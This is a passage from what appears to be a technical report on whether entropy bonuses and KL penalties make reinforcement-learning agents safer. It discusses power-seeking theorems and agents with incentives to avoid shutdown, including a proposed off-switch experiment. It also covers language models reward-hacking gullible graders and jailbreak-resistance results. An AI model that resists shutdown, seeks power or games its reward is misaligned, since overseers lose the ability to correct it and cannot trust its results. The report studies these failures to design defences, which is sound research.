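| 10 | 2 of 6 | 99.3% | 0.7% |
| 5 | 2 of 6 | 0.7% | 99.3% |
| 0 | 2 of 6 | under 0.1% | over 99.9% |

Pac-Man survives two-thirds of the time, averaged over the six arrangements. A higher temperature brings the rows closer together but can't change this average. Each outcome receives each utility equally often, and the agent's choice depends only on the utilities, so each outcome has an average probability of one-third at every temperature. Making the agent more random therefore doesn't weaken its average tendency toward the larger set across these goals.

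Turner and Tadepalli count survival as *power-seeking* because Pac-Man can reach many more outcomes alive than dead. They worry that under most goals, a capable agent in the real world would avoid being switched off or acquire resources for the same reason. Whether that harms anyone depends on what the agent does with its options, which the theorem doesn't address.

The theorem also covers quantilizers whose base distribution is uniform over the available outcomes. With q = 2/3, Pac-Man picks with equal probability between the two outcomes he values most. He survives half the time in four of the arrangements and always in the other two, so the average is again two-thirds. This agent is mild in that it doesn't always pick its favorite outcome, but it still tends to choose from the larger set.

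A trusted base policy can make harm less likely. If people almost never reach some set of dangerous outcomes, the quantilizer's bound keeps those outcomes rare whatever its goal is, so rearranging the goal can't make them likely. A KL penalty doesn't guarantee this, because a goal that values those outcomes highly enough will outweigh the penalty.

### What the count leaves out

The theorem gives every rearrangement of the utilities equal weight. Designers, however, choose rewards deliberately, and they may choose one of the minority under which the agent stays harmless. Turner and Tadepalli also point out that training on a reward shapes an agent's behavior but doesn't guarantee that the agent will keep pursuing that reward in new situations. The theorem describes a tendency across goals and doesn't predict what any particular agent will do.

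The agent must also be able to reach the larger set. In the adventure game *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent can reach far more screens by leaving the first room than by staying in it, so an agent that picked its final screen by reward would leave under most rewards. But the learning algorithm DQN explores too poorly to leave the room under any of the item-based rewards that Turner and Tadepalli consider, so changing those rewards can't redirect it. Turner and Tadepalli expect better algorithms to be more retargetable because they explore more. This counts against treating an entropy bonus as a safety measure, since better exploration is one of the main reasons for adding it.

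Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge that their results don't prove anyone will build an agent that seeks power over people. The results don't apply if the decision process isn't retargetable, and they are less worrying if the agent's goals match ours or if changing the goal redirects only the agent's immediate actions. Still, the theorem implies that someone who doesn't know what an agent's goal will be can't assume that choosing outcomes more randomly will keep it away from power.

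### Random plans that succeed

In MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), Rob Bensinger considers plans drawn at random from everything that anyone could write down, with shorter plans more likely. Almost all such plans accomplish nothing. But if one of them would achieve something far beyond present human ability, such as working out how to run a simulated human brain at high speed, Bensinger claims that carrying it out would very probably kill everyone.

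He gives three reasons. First, a task that hard takes enough knowledge and technology to do many other dangerous things. Second, a plan is more likely to work if it also gathers resources and removes possible threats. Third, people are both a resource and a possible threat, because we are made of useful matter, depend on more of it, and could build a rival machine. On this view, the danger comes from the task and doesn't require an agent that hates anyone.

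Keeping only the successful plans is a kind of conditioning, like the quantilizer's, so the result depends on the starting distribution as much as on the task. Suppose harmful plans are 100 times as likely to succeed as harmless ones. If half of all plans are harmful, 99% of the successful ones will be harmful, compared with 0.01% if only one plan in a million is harmful. Bensinger therefore needs to show that AI systems' plans come from something like his distribution.

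He argues that current machine learning is on course to produce systems whose plans are closer to random draws than to what a civilization of human geniuses would write. He says the same of systems that imitate people, because a system can predict people without thinking as they do, just as a weather model can predict clouds without being one.

In the comments on *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, the AI researcher Quintin Pope objects that one can describe any process for generating plans as random sampling under some prior, so the description alone implies nothing about danger. To reach Bensinger's conclusion, one would have to specify the prior and how it differs from the one that human learning produces. Pope sees no reason to think a weighting by length describes how neural networks learn. He adds that training on human data gives networks at least some human-like tendencies.

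Another commenter asks why it isn't enough that the two priors differ, since an arbitrary prior seems unlikely to favor the kinds of plans that people make. Pope answers that people's learning tendencies also differ, yet we aren't all hopelessly at odds. A third commenter suggests restating the argument as a claim about what human plans have that machine plans will lack. This version is better because researchers could test it by comparing the plans that people and machines produce for the same unfamiliar tasks.

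The weighting by length also makes Bensinger's conclusion less certain than it looks. Suppose each additional bit halves a plan's weight, as in Solomonoff induction, and seizing a rival's computers takes 20 more bits to describe. Successful plans that include this step would then have to outnumber those that don't by about a million to one to outweigh them. But instructions to protect people also add length, so the harmless plan may be the longer one. Nobody knows which effect would be larger for a task this hard.

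Gyges raises a broader objection in *Counting Arguments and AI*, comparing arguments from the size of the space of possible minds to the creationist argument that useful proteins are too rare to arise by chance. Evolution makes small changes to proteins that already work rather than drawing new ones at random, and working proteins tend to resemble each other. Developers likewise start from existing systems and enormous amounts of human data, and they can study each system before building the next. A neural network drawn at random is untrained, and its output is noise.

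The remark about noise doesn't answer Bensinger's argument, because he discards the useless plans before counting the rest. The point about small steps answers it as long as the steps stay small enough for developers to notice when something goes wrong. Gyges claims only that disaster isn't inevitable, not that AI is safe.

None of this makes a uniform policy over plans any safer. Pope and Gyges argue that real AI systems don't draw their plans from a vast list in which every plan is equally likely. A designer who gives an agent an entropy bonus over whole plans has chosen such a list as the reference, so she can't rely on their best objection.

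### When a uniform policy is harmless

But most agents with an entropy bonus choose small movements one at a time rather than whole plans, and random movements rarely accomplish anything. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to driving, where turning the steering wheel at random is different from driving to a randomly chosen destination.

Picking actions at random and picking outcomes at random can lead to opposite results. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player begins with five possible actions. Suppose that only climbing down a ladder avoids death. A player who picks an action at random dies four times out of five. But a player who picks a final screen at random, from all those reachable after 1,000 steps, will almost always climb down, because nearly all of those screens lie beyond the ladder.

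Choosing moves at random is a strong safeguard against a harm that takes many precise steps. Suppose an exploit requires ten particular moves in a row, each out of four possibilities. A uniform policy completes it about once in a million attempts. If the exploit earns 6 points and every other sequence earns nothing, an agent with an entropy reward and b = 1 completes it only 0.04% of the time. This safeguard fails abruptly as b falls. The agent completes the exploit half the time at b ≈ 0.43 and almost always at b = 0.25.

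A useful job that takes ten precise moves is just as rare under the uniform policy as an equally precise exploit, so a penalty strong enough to prevent the exploit may also prevent the job. An entropy bonus can prevent only the exploit if the exploit takes more coordination than the job or earns less reward, but not otherwise. For the household robot in the first section, covering the sensor with a cloth was a single action, so the exploit took no more coordination than the job.

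Random movement can still do harm. A robot arm moving at random does no damage over an empty table, but it would injure a patient in surgery. A driver who turns the wheel at random won't reach a dangerous destination, but she may well hit somebody.

In one situation, a uniform policy deserves trust for the same reason a human record does: people have examined every option on the list and found it acceptable. Choosing evenly among those options is then rarely harmful, and an entropy bonus over the list is a penalty toward a trusted base policy. If the exploit is removed from the 100 plans, the agent can't do harm at any penalty weight, though duplicates of the other 99 may make it less useful.

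But the examination has to cover combinations too. Suppose a cleaning robot has ten products, each safe when used alone, but two of them give off a toxic gas when mixed. A robot that picks two different products at random will choose that pair one time in 45 on average. An agent that acts repeatedly can also learn to prefer situations that give it more choices, a problem discussed in the next section.

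Reviewers can also miss a harmful option in a long list. One such option may be rare enough to accept, but if a program later adds reworded versions of it without another review, its share grows just as the fraudulent email's did.

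## What an entropy bonus makes an agent want

An entropy reward counts toward the value of future states, so an agent that receives one favors situations where it can keep acting randomly, even if the task gives it no reason to be there. Saying that the agent "wants" these situations is shorthand for saying that they score higher under its objective.

Suppose an agent always has n harmless actions and earns nothing for any of them. A discount factor γ, just below 1, shrinks each reward a little for every step the agent must wait for it. The agent does best by choosing evenly, so its situation is worth

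$$V = b\log n + \gamma\, b\log n + \gamma^2\, b\log n + \dots = \frac{b\log n}{1-\gamma}$$

With four actions, a bonus weight of b = 1 and a discount factor of γ = 0.99, an agent that acts uniformly at random forever earns a discounted entropy bonus of 139 points. It earns nothing more once the episode ends, so it has a reason to keep going even when there is no work left. Moving to a place with eight actions would add another 69 points.

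### Agents that earn only entropy

*Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space* (Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues, 2024) describes agents whose only reward is entropy. One of them lives in a grid of four rooms with food in a corner of each. It has up to nine moves and loses a unit of energy at every step. At zero energy it dies and can only stay put, so it collects no more entropy. The agent learned to eat, and it roamed through all four rooms when it had plenty of energy. When its energy ran low, it headed for food with almost no randomness, giving up entropy now to collect more later.

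In another grid, a cat chases the agent and kills it on contact. The agent often teased the cat and then led it around an obstacle, which left the food unguarded. It ran from the cat when it had energy to spare and risked capture when it was close to starving.

The objective didn't include eating or survival. Survival isn't unique to entropy rewards, since a comparison agent that earned one point for each step alive also learned to survive, though with less varied behavior. An entropy reward works much like that point per step. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026), which extends the theory to agents with noisy observations, also describes the resulting behavior as life-preserving.

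### Avoiding the end of the task

Most engineers combine an entropy bonus with a task reward, which can outweigh the bonus. Yu and colleagues studied what happens when the task reward doesn't outweigh it. SimpleChain, their corridor task from the first section, has five positions. The agent starts at the left end, loses 0.05 points a step, and finishes only by reaching the right end. It acts by picking a number between −1 and 1. Numbers below 0.8 move it left, and the rest move it right. Choosing uniformly over the whole range gives an entropy of log 2 ≈ 0.69, which earns the agent about 0.14 points a step at b = 0.2. The agent therefore gains a net 0.09 points for each step it spends in the corridor, and nothing after it leaves.

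Yu and colleagues compared three versions of soft actor-critic (SAC), with nine training runs each. Standard SAC uses both an entropy cost and an entropy reward. SACLite keeps only the entropy cost. SACZero keeps both but subtracts a running average from the entropy reward, so that the reward averages zero. With b fixed at 0.2, SAC hardly learned to leave the corridor, while the other two learned to leave it reliably. When SAC could adjust b during training, it eventually reached the exit every time, but it took longer to learn. In a version where reaching the right end didn't end the episode, all three did equally well, which suggests that SAC's difficulty came from the episode ending there.

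A simulated two-legged robot could earn 300 points by walking to a distant goal, but it lost 100 if it fell, which ended the episode. After about a million training steps with SAC, the robot began doing the splits on the ground. In that position it neither fell nor moved forward, so it could collect the entropy bonus until the episode reached its limit of 1,600 steps. The bonus had decayed by about 1.2 million training steps, but Yu and colleagues still found the robot doing the splits at 2 million. The penalty for falling could also discourage walking, but robots trained with SACLite and SACZero faced the same penalty and soon got past this stage.

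On a harder course with pits and stairs, SACZero did worse than SACLite. Subtracting the average removes the general incentive to prolong an episode, but the agent still gets more reward in some situations than in others for reasons unrelated to the task.

Yu and colleagues' wider tests gave mixed results. SAC, SACLite and SACZero learned about equally well on most of the four standard walking and running tasks. SACLite did much better than SAC on three of eight tasks from another collection, and the two were nearly equal on the other five. In six navigation tasks, the robot was allowed to break a safety rule at most once every 2,000 steps on average. SACLite and SACZero met that limit by the end of training, but SAC had trouble meeting it in the two tasks that involved pushing an object.

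Dropping the entropy reward may not reduce robustness either. When Yu and colleagues added an unexpected wall to a navigation task, SACLite averaged 9.68 points and SAC averaged 9.46. This result comes from only one task, but it suggests that the entropy cost may provide some of the robustness that Eysenbach and Levine attribute to maximizing reward and entropy together.

Later work also favors dropping the entropy reward, though perhaps for a different reason. *Dissecting Discrete Soft Actor-Critic* (Asad, Babanezhad and Vaswani, 2025) examines a version of SAC for discrete actions that plays Atari games badly. Removing the entropy reward while keeping the entropy cost improved its performance substantially across 20 games, with five runs per game. Removing the entropy cost as well cut its human-normalized score from 0.92 to about zero.

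But both versions could do well when the experimenters fixed b at a value tuned for each game. The entropy reward did the most harm when the algorithm adjusted b automatically. *Revisiting Discrete Soft Actor-Critic* (2022) suggests that this happens because a sudden change in the policy changes its entropy, which shifts the targets for the value estimates. If so, dropping the entropy reward helps partly by making learning steadier, whether or not the agent was avoiding the end of the game. Alternatively, tuning may have selected values of b too small to do harm.

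### The constant that decides when to stop

An entropy reward and a KL penalty toward the uniform policy differ only by the constant b log n at each step, where n is the finite number of actions. That constant matters when the agent can end its episode. The entropy reward is positive whenever the agent acts at all randomly, while a KL penalty toward any policy, including the uniform one, adds at most zero to the reward. Since the agent gets zero after the episode ends, the entropy reward gives it a reason to continue, and the KL penalty can give it a reason to stop.

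The table compares two plans in SimpleChain. Its figures were calculated for this report from Yu and colleagues' numbers and are not results from their paper. The calculation uses b = 0.2 and γ = 0.99, and subtracts 0.05 points for every move. An agent that wanders picks actions uniformly from the whole range, so it moves right 10% of the time and takes 9,220 steps on average to get out. An agent that leaves picks actions uniformly between 0.8 and 1 and gets out in four steps.

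| Plan | Task reward alone | With entropy reward | With KL penalty toward uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wander | −4.9 | +8.8 | −4.9 |
| Leave | −0.2 | −1.5 | −2.0 |

Wandering scores higher than leaving with the entropy reward but lower with the KL penalty. The two columns differ only by 0.14 points for each step before the exit. After discounting, the difference adds up to 13.7 points for wandering and 0.5 for leaving.

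A strong KL penalty can also keep the agent in the corridor, because it penalizes the precise moves needed to leave. Between these two plans, the agent prefers to stay once b exceeds about 0.52 with the KL penalty, or about 0.063 with the entropy reward.

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues observed the same contrast in their grid of four rooms. When they replaced entropy with a KL penalty toward a uniform policy over the actions available in each state, the best possible score became zero in every state, including death. The agent therefore had no preference between living and dying, and it died very quickly.

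They also point out that this depends on which actions the reference policy includes. If it spreads probability evenly over the same nine moves in every state, a dead agent incurs a penalty of b log 9 at every step because it can no longer make eight of them. The KL penalty then produces the same behavior as the entropy bonus. A designer who wants to know whether an agent will avoid an ending therefore has to check what penalties the objective applies afterward.

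When actions are continuous, even the sign of the entropy reward can depend on the units. If SimpleChain's agent picked a number between −0.1 and 0.1 instead, with the boundary scaled to match, choosing uniformly would have an entropy of log 0.2 ≈ −1.61. At b = 0.2, the bonus would subtract 0.32 points a step. Yu and colleagues warn that negative entropy can make an agent end its task too early. The KL divergence from the uniform policy doesn't change when the designer rescales the range.

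A KL penalty can create this bias toward ending early whatever units are used. Suppose each round of a game offers ten actions, one that earns a point and nine that lose a point, and quitting earns nothing. An agent that maximizes only points keeps playing and earns one each round. At b = 1, a round is worth 1.80 points with an entropy reward but −0.51 with a KL penalty toward the uniform policy, so the agent with the KL penalty quits.

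A better reference removes the problem. If the trusted policy picks the right action 90% of the time, a round is worth 0.91 points and the agent keeps playing. The agent incurs no penalty for following the reference, so it has no reason to quit early if the reference earns at least as much as quitting. All of this follows from the formula, and none of the experiments in this section tests it for a KL penalty.

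### When the task needs precision

An entropy reward can mislead an agent even when every route takes the same number of steps. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) gives an example in which the agent chooses two numbers, each between −1 and 1. If the first number is negative, the agent reaches a good state; otherwise, it reaches a bad one. In the good state, a second number between −0.1 and 0.1 earns 1 point, and any other loses 20. In the bad state, every number loses 1 point.

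A maximizer goes to the good state and picks a number near zero. With b = 1 and γ = 0.99, the entropy reward makes the two states worth

$$0.99\log\big(0.2e^{1}+1.8e^{-20}\big)\approx -0.603 \quad\text{(good)}, \qquad 0.99\log\big(2e^{-1}\big)\approx -0.304 \quad\text{(bad)}$$

The numbers 0.2 and 2 are the widths of the ranges the agent can reasonably choose from. The bad state scores higher because the agent's actions there don't matter, so it can act completely at random. SAC learned to go to the bad state almost every time. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm that the experimenters ran without an entropy bonus, learned to go to the good state.

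The exact solution is less extreme than SAC's. A gap of 0.30 makes the bad state only 1.35 times as likely as the good one, so the ideal agent would go to the bad state 57% of the time. SAC's policy here has a single peak, which has to sit mainly on one side, and training put it on the bad state's side.

Because both routes take two steps, the constant cancels, and a KL penalty toward the uniform policy would rank the states in the same order. A trusted policy can reverse the order. If people in the good state picked a number in the narrow range 90% of the time, a KL penalty toward their behavior would make the good state worth 0.89 and the bad one −0.99. (These comparisons are also calculations made here.)

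Zhang and colleagues prove that such a trap can be added to any task with continuous actions. They insert an extra state between a chosen state and each of its successors. In each extra state, part of the action range continues the original task and another part leads to a dead end. By adjusting the widths of these parts and the reward at the dead end, they can make the best policy under an entropy reward follow any distribution at the chosen state. The policy that maximizes ordinary reward needn't change. With enough traps, the agent with the entropy reward does as badly as the worst policy in the original task. The theorem doesn't show how often such traps occur in tasks that weren't designed to contain them.

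The control experiments suggest that something similar occurs. Zhang and colleagues trained SAC and PPO five times each on several tasks. SAC did worse than PPO at driving a vehicle along a curved track at high speed, flying a four-rotor drone along a path, and controlling a four-legged robot. SAC had learned to fly a simplified model of the drone. At one critical moment in the driving task, SAC's policy steered further off the track, while PPO's braked and steered back. SAC did better on three other tasks, including Hopper, where entropy encouraged a risky forward lean that later led to better hopping.

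SAC and PPO differ in much more than entropy, so comparing them can't isolate the cause. Two further tests are more convincing. The experimenters trained a second set of value estimates on SAC's data without the entropy reward, and these favored the correct maneuver at the critical moment. They then had SAC use the second set wherever the two sets strongly disagreed, and its driving and flying improved. Letting SAC adjust b automatically helped on some of the hard tasks, but it never outperformed PPO.

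### Staying switched on

An agent that is shut down stops collecting entropy, just as it does when an episode ends. If its value estimates treat shutdown as an ending, and if it can influence whether shutdown happens, an entropy reward gives it a reason to prevent shutdown. The idle agent with four actions would lose 139 points by being shut down, even though it has no work left. A preference for having many options kept the agents of Massiani and colleagues safe near a cliff, but near an off switch the same preference works against the people who may need to use it. Turner and Tadepalli's results suggest that many agents would tend to keep their options open anyway, and an entropy bonus rewards them directly for doing so.

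This is an inference, because none of the experiments described above includes an off switch. The cat in the grid comes closest, since it can kill the agent and the agent outmaneuvers it. But the researchers computed that agent's policy with full knowledge of how the cat moves. A real agent would have to learn what the switch does and how to interfere with it.

Engineers could also remove the incentive by changing how they handle the end of an episode. Yu and colleagues describe a common convention for time limits, in which an episode that stops only because time has run out is valued as if it had continued. If engineers treated shutdown the same way, the agent's value estimates would include no loss from it. Using only an entropy cost would also remove the reward for staying on. Shrinking b during training would reduce that reward, although the robot doing the splits shows that a habit can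 outlast the bonus that produced it.

Even with these measures, any agent that expects positive rewards from its task has a reason to stay on, and a KL penalty toward a trusted policy may not outweigh it. Suppose the operators block the off switch once in a million opportunities. At b = 1, an agent that is certain to block it receives a one-time penalty of log 1,000,000 ≈ 13.8 points. If the agent earns 1 point a minute from its task after all penalties, staying on is worth 100 points at γ = 0.99.

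A small experiment could test the effect of entropy. In a grid world, a simulated operator would sometimes press a button that ends the episode, and the agent could disable the button by stepping on a certain square, at a small penalty. At first there would be no task reward, so the task would give the agent no reason to prolong the episode. Experimenters would train separate agents with an entropy cost alone, an entropy reward, an entropy reward with its average subtracted, a KL penalty toward the uniform policy, and a KL penalty toward operators who avoid the square. Agents that move randomly will sometimes step on the square by accident, and the agents trained with only an entropy cost would provide a baseline for how often this happens.

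If the inference is right, agents with the ordinary entropy reward will disable the button more often than that, and the difference will grow with b and with the number of available actions. Treating shutdown as a time limit should remove the difference. Adding a task reward would then show whether the effect of entropy matters next to the ordinary incentive to keep working. If the agents with an entropy reward disable the button no more often than the others, the mechanism is probably too weak to worry about in agents this simple.

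## What experiments show when each penalty is varied

The formula for the penalized objective implies that an anchor should hurt performance when the reward is accurate and help when the reward is wrong, because it limits good actions as well as bad ones. Researchers who varied the weight of a KL penalty have found both effects. They have tested entropy much less as a defense against a wrong reward, and it did poorly in the one direct test on harmful requests.

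### An accurate checker and a gullible one

In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained language models on school math problems using one of two sources of reward, then measured their accuracy on new problems. One source was a fixed rule that compared the model's final answer with the known one. The other was a second language model that saw the correct answer and graded each solution from 1 to 5. They trained the models with a variant of GRPO (group relative policy optimization), an algorithm that samples several answers to each problem and reinforces the ones that score above the group's average. The reference for the KL penalty was the model before this training.

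| Reward | Model size (parameters) | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Fixed rule | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Grader model | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Grader model | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

The last row gives the clearest evidence for an anchor in these experiments. Without a penalty, training against a grader ruined a model that could already solve more than a third of the problems. Its answers filled up with brackets and invented HTML tags, and the grader wrongly gave them high marks. The KL penalty prevented most of the damage, and accuracy rose by 18 points instead. With the fixed rule, the same kind of penalty lowered the smaller model's accuracy by about eight points and the larger model's by almost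 nothing.

The smaller model, used as the reference, solved 3% of the problems before training. Staying close to it meant staying close to a policy that is nearly always wrong, which probably explains the eight points. The reference was still useful against the grader, presumably because it seldom wrote strings of brackets.

These are small models by current standards. The smaller model's figures are averages over three training runs, and its gain from the penalty under the grader (24.2% against 20.7%) is about as large as the variation between runs. The larger model's figures include no measure of spread.

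A second test used a learned reward model, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback. GPT-4.1-Nano, a small commercial model, supplied the preferences used to train the reward model and also judged the finished models, so its judgments served as the true reward. Ackermann and colleagues searched for the best strength of each penalty. At 3 billion parameters, the model beat a reference answer in 26.3% of comparisons before training, 44.2% after training without a penalty, and 52.8% after training with a KL penalty. The two smaller models also did better with the KL penalty, by four and six percentage points.

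The method that did best in both tests, *gradient regularization*, uses no reference policy. It subtracts a multiple of the squared length of the reward's gradient from the objective, which steers training toward policies whose score barely changes when their parameters change a little. This is meant to avoid exploits, which are often narrow peaks in the reward. For example, a wrong answer may score well only with one particular arrangement of brackets, whereas a correct solution still scores well when reworded. Ackermann and colleagues prove a version of this for continuous actions and a true reward that changes smoothly. They concede that a broad, flat region of the proxy reward can also be wrong, and that the method might then make hacking worse.

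Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) point out in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that gradient regularization changes nothing when a checker accepts every answer, however many are wrong, because the gradient is zero everywhere. In their own test, a simple one-step task with a small neural network, the probability of hacking rose under gradient regularization. The method's success on math problems therefore does not mean that it can replace a trusted policy in general.

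### The same trade in pictures

Experiments with image generators show both the drawback and the benefit of anchoring. In *GARDO*, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which generates pictures from written descriptions, on one of two narrow scores. One measured whether the picture legibly contained the requested text. The other, GenEval, measured whether it showed the right objects in the right numbers, colors and positions. Neither score measures whether the picture looks good, so the experimenters also used several other automated scores, including HPSv3, which predicts human preferences. They also measured how much pictures generated from the same description differed from each other.

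| Trained on | KL weight | Score used in training | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | – | 0.58 (text), 0.63 (GenEval) | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| Text | 0 | 0.92 | 8.32 | 19.37 |
| Text | 0.01 | 0.86 | 9.89 | 21.32 |
| GenEval | 0 | 0.94 | 6.91 | 15.91 |
| GenEval | 0.01 | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.73 |

Without the penalty, the pictures scored well on the trained measure but became noisy, with blurred backgrounds. Adding the penalty lowered their scores on that measure by 6 to 13 points out of 100 after the same number of steps, but they scored slightly better than the original model's pictures on HPSv3. The penalty also preserved nearly all the diversity, although it doesn't reward diversity directly. This fits Korbak and colleagues' argument that the anchor mainly serves to prevent the model from collapsing onto a few outputs.

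A strong KL penalty keeps the generator close to its original policy, and this hurt performance most clearly where the reward was hard to exploit. The experimenters trained the generator to draw between one and nine objects and then asked for ten, which it had almost never managed before this training. It succeeded 9% of the time with a KL weight of 0.04, 27% with 0.01 and 28% with no penalty.

He and colleagues' own method also has a separate diversity term, which compares the pictures in a group of 24 and gives extra credit to good ones that differ from their nearest neighbor. They tested the method with and without this term and left the rest unchanged, including a KL penalty that applied only to the roughly 10% of pictures whose scores looked least trustworthy. On the GenEval task, the term raised diversity from 19.98 to 24.95 and HPSv3 from 8.61 to 9.27.

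This is the closest any of these studies comes to varying spread and anchor separately, and it suggests that their benefits can add together. But the diversity term rewards only pictures that already score above the group's average, whereas an entropy bonus would also reward strange, bad ones. The image results also do not include the diversity term without an anchor, so they do not show whether spread alone would have protected the pictures.

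### Moving the anchor during training

An agent can also use its own recent policy as the reference and update that reference from time to time. In theory, as the first section showed, k rounds with weight b are equivalent to one round with weight b/k. Ackermann and colleagues derive the same result and then test it.

Ackermann and colleagues borrow their test setup from Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). A large "gold" reward model stands in for people and labels pairs of texts. Experimenters use those labels to train a second, "proxy" reward model, then train the language model on the proxy's scores. At any point, they can check whether the gold score is still rising along with the proxy score. Ackermann and colleagues also cite the 2022 paper's warning that the KL penalty slows training and may not improve the result.

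The task was to summarize Reddit posts. The table gives the share of comparisons that each model's summaries won against a reference summary, with the gold model as judge.

| Model | Before training | Fixed reference | Reference reset at intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion | 17.8% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 25.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 16.4% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
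| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 28.1% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Ackermann and colleagues tried a range of penalty weights with a fixed reference on the smaller Pythia model, and none reached as high a gold score as resetting the reference did. This suggests that resetting does more than weaken the penalty.

The algebra is correct, but it describes a policy that solves the objective exactly, and real training stops short of that. Two runs with the same exact solution can therefore follow different paths and end at different policies. Ackermann and colleagues propose that resets lead to flatter regions. In one run that they tracked closely, the gradient grew sharply after each reset and shrank once the reward had leveled off. The proxy's error on the model's current summaries shrank with it, though this is a correlation within a single run. Resetting also takes many more training steps, and its advantage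 did not carry over to the other preference task, where it did slightly better than a fixed reference at one model size and worse at two.

A better average score isn't enough for someone who relies on the reference for safety. Once the reference has moved, a record of the original policy's behavior no longer limits what the trained policy might do, and an exploit that has started to spread becomes part of the new reference. The image experiments by He and colleagues, which also reset the reference, may show a faint sign of this. Between 600 and 1,400 steps of training on legible text, the text score rose from 0.92 to 0.96, while HPSv3 fell from 9.75 to 9.51 and the GenEval score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. These drops are small and come from a single comparison.

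### States visited instead of actions taken

All of these penalties compare the actions that two policies would take in the same situation, so they can miss a large change in where the agent spends its time. Suppose a robot's operators spend one working day in a thousand in a storeroom, while the robot goes there every morning, stays all day, and does exactly what they would do there. The robot differs from them in one choice a day, so over a day of 1,000 minutes its action divergence averages log(1,000)/1,000, or about 0.007 nats a minute. The divergence between the two distributions of places is log 1,000, or about 6.9 nats.

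Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan proposed penalizing this second quantity in *Correlated Proxies* (2024). They compare *occupancy measures*, which record how often each policy visits each state and acts in each way there. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, asked whether such a penalty could work even in principle in four small grid worlds. In each one they trained three agents. The *safe* agent learned in a version of the world without the exploit and then stopped learning. The *hacking* agent learned from the faulty reward, and the *intended* agent from the true one. A useful penalty weight λ has to give the intended agent the highest total of the three, where the total is

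$$F(\pi) = J(\pi) - \lambda\, D(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_{\text{safe}})$$

Here J is the faulty reward that the agent collects, μ is the occupancy measure and D is the divergence. To beat the safe agent, the intended one must gain more reward than its penalty costs. To beat the hacking agent, the penalty must take away more than the exploit earns. When the exploit lies further from the safe policy than the intended behavior does, the two conditions together are

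$$\frac{J_{\text{hack}} - J_{\text{int}}}{D_{\text{hack}} - D_{\text{int}}} \;<\; \lambda \;<\; \frac{J_{\text{int}} - J_{\text{safe}}}{D_{\text{int}}}$$

The household robot from the first section passes this test. Always vacuuming earns 2 points and is 0.51 nats from the operators' behavior. Always covering the sensor earns 3 points and is 4.61 nats away, while the operators' own behavior earns 1.52. Any weight between 0.24 and 0.94 therefore ranks vacuuming first. If the operators instead mopped 94% of the time, vacuumed 5% and covered the sensor 1%, vacuuming would be 3.00 nats away and no weight would work. The weight would have to be above 0.62 to rank vacuuming over covering the sensor, but below 0.31 to rank it over the operators' behavior. With a uniform reference, any such robot fails the test, because always vacuuming and always covering the sensor are equally far from uniform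 and covering the sensor earns more.

Opryshko and colleagues ran the test with ten random seeds per world and two measures of divergence, KL and the square root of chi-squared. They also used two types of randomized agent. The "soft-Q" agents chose actions with probabilities that rise exponentially with estimated value, and the "epsilon-greedy" agents acted at random 5% of the time and otherwise took the action that looked best. The table shows the percentage of seeds in which a suitable weight existed.

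| Grid world and its exploit | Soft-Q, KL | Soft-Q, root chi-squared | Epsilon-greedy, KL | Epsilon-greedy, root chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a box up, with a faulty cell that pays for moving it down | 0% | 0% | 40% | 60% |
| Reach a goal, with a forbidden shortcut that costs nothing when a supervisor is away | 100% | 100% | 50% | 40% |
| Water tomatoes, with a bucket that makes every tomato look watered | 0% | 0% | 0% | 30% |
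| Collect diamonds, with a switch that makes rocks pay more | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In most cases there was no suitable weight. The pattern also depends heavily on how the agents randomize, which is a reason to be cautious about any single column. In the first world, every soft-Q seed failed and about half of the epsilon-greedy seeds passed, while in the second, the soft-Q agents did better.

The test ranks three finished policies without training any with the penalty, so it can mislead in both directions. A robot with a weight of 0.25 passes, yet the policy that maximizes the penalized objective at that weight covers the sensor 47% of the time. And when no weight passes, training might still produce a fourth policy better than the safe one. For the robot whose operators mostly mop, the possible gain is very small. The best weight gives the owner about 1.06 points a minute, compared with 1.04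 from the operators and 2 from constant vacuuming. An anchor strong enough to suppress the exploit also suppresses the improvement, because the operators rarely did either. Opryshko and colleagues explain their result this way.

They use the test to argue for their own method, which has no reference policy. Before the agent learns from a surprising experience, a program forecasts how the agent would behave with and without that experience, scores both forecasts with the agent's current estimates of reward, and discards the experience if including it lowers the score. Across seven tasks, the method came close to an agent trained on the true reward. But it needs a starting set of experiences without exploits, so the designer still has to trust a collection of data instead of a policy. Without that set, the method did no better than ordinary training in the box world.

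### Paying a language model for randomness

Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Instincts*, ran one of the few experiments that bear directly on entropy and harm. They found that language models trained to refuse harmful requests are more certain of their words when they refuse than when they are tricked into complying. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average entropy per token was 0.48 in safe replies and 1.16 in harmful ones. So they trained models with low entropy as the only reward, without labels marking which replies were safe, and kept a KL penalty toward the original model. For comparison, they trained some models to maximize entropy and others on random rewards.

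The table shows how often each model resisted 20 kinds of *jailbreak*, meaning a prompt designed to get a model to answer a harmful request.

| Reward | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 84.3% | 84.7% |
| Random | 85.2% | 84.9% |
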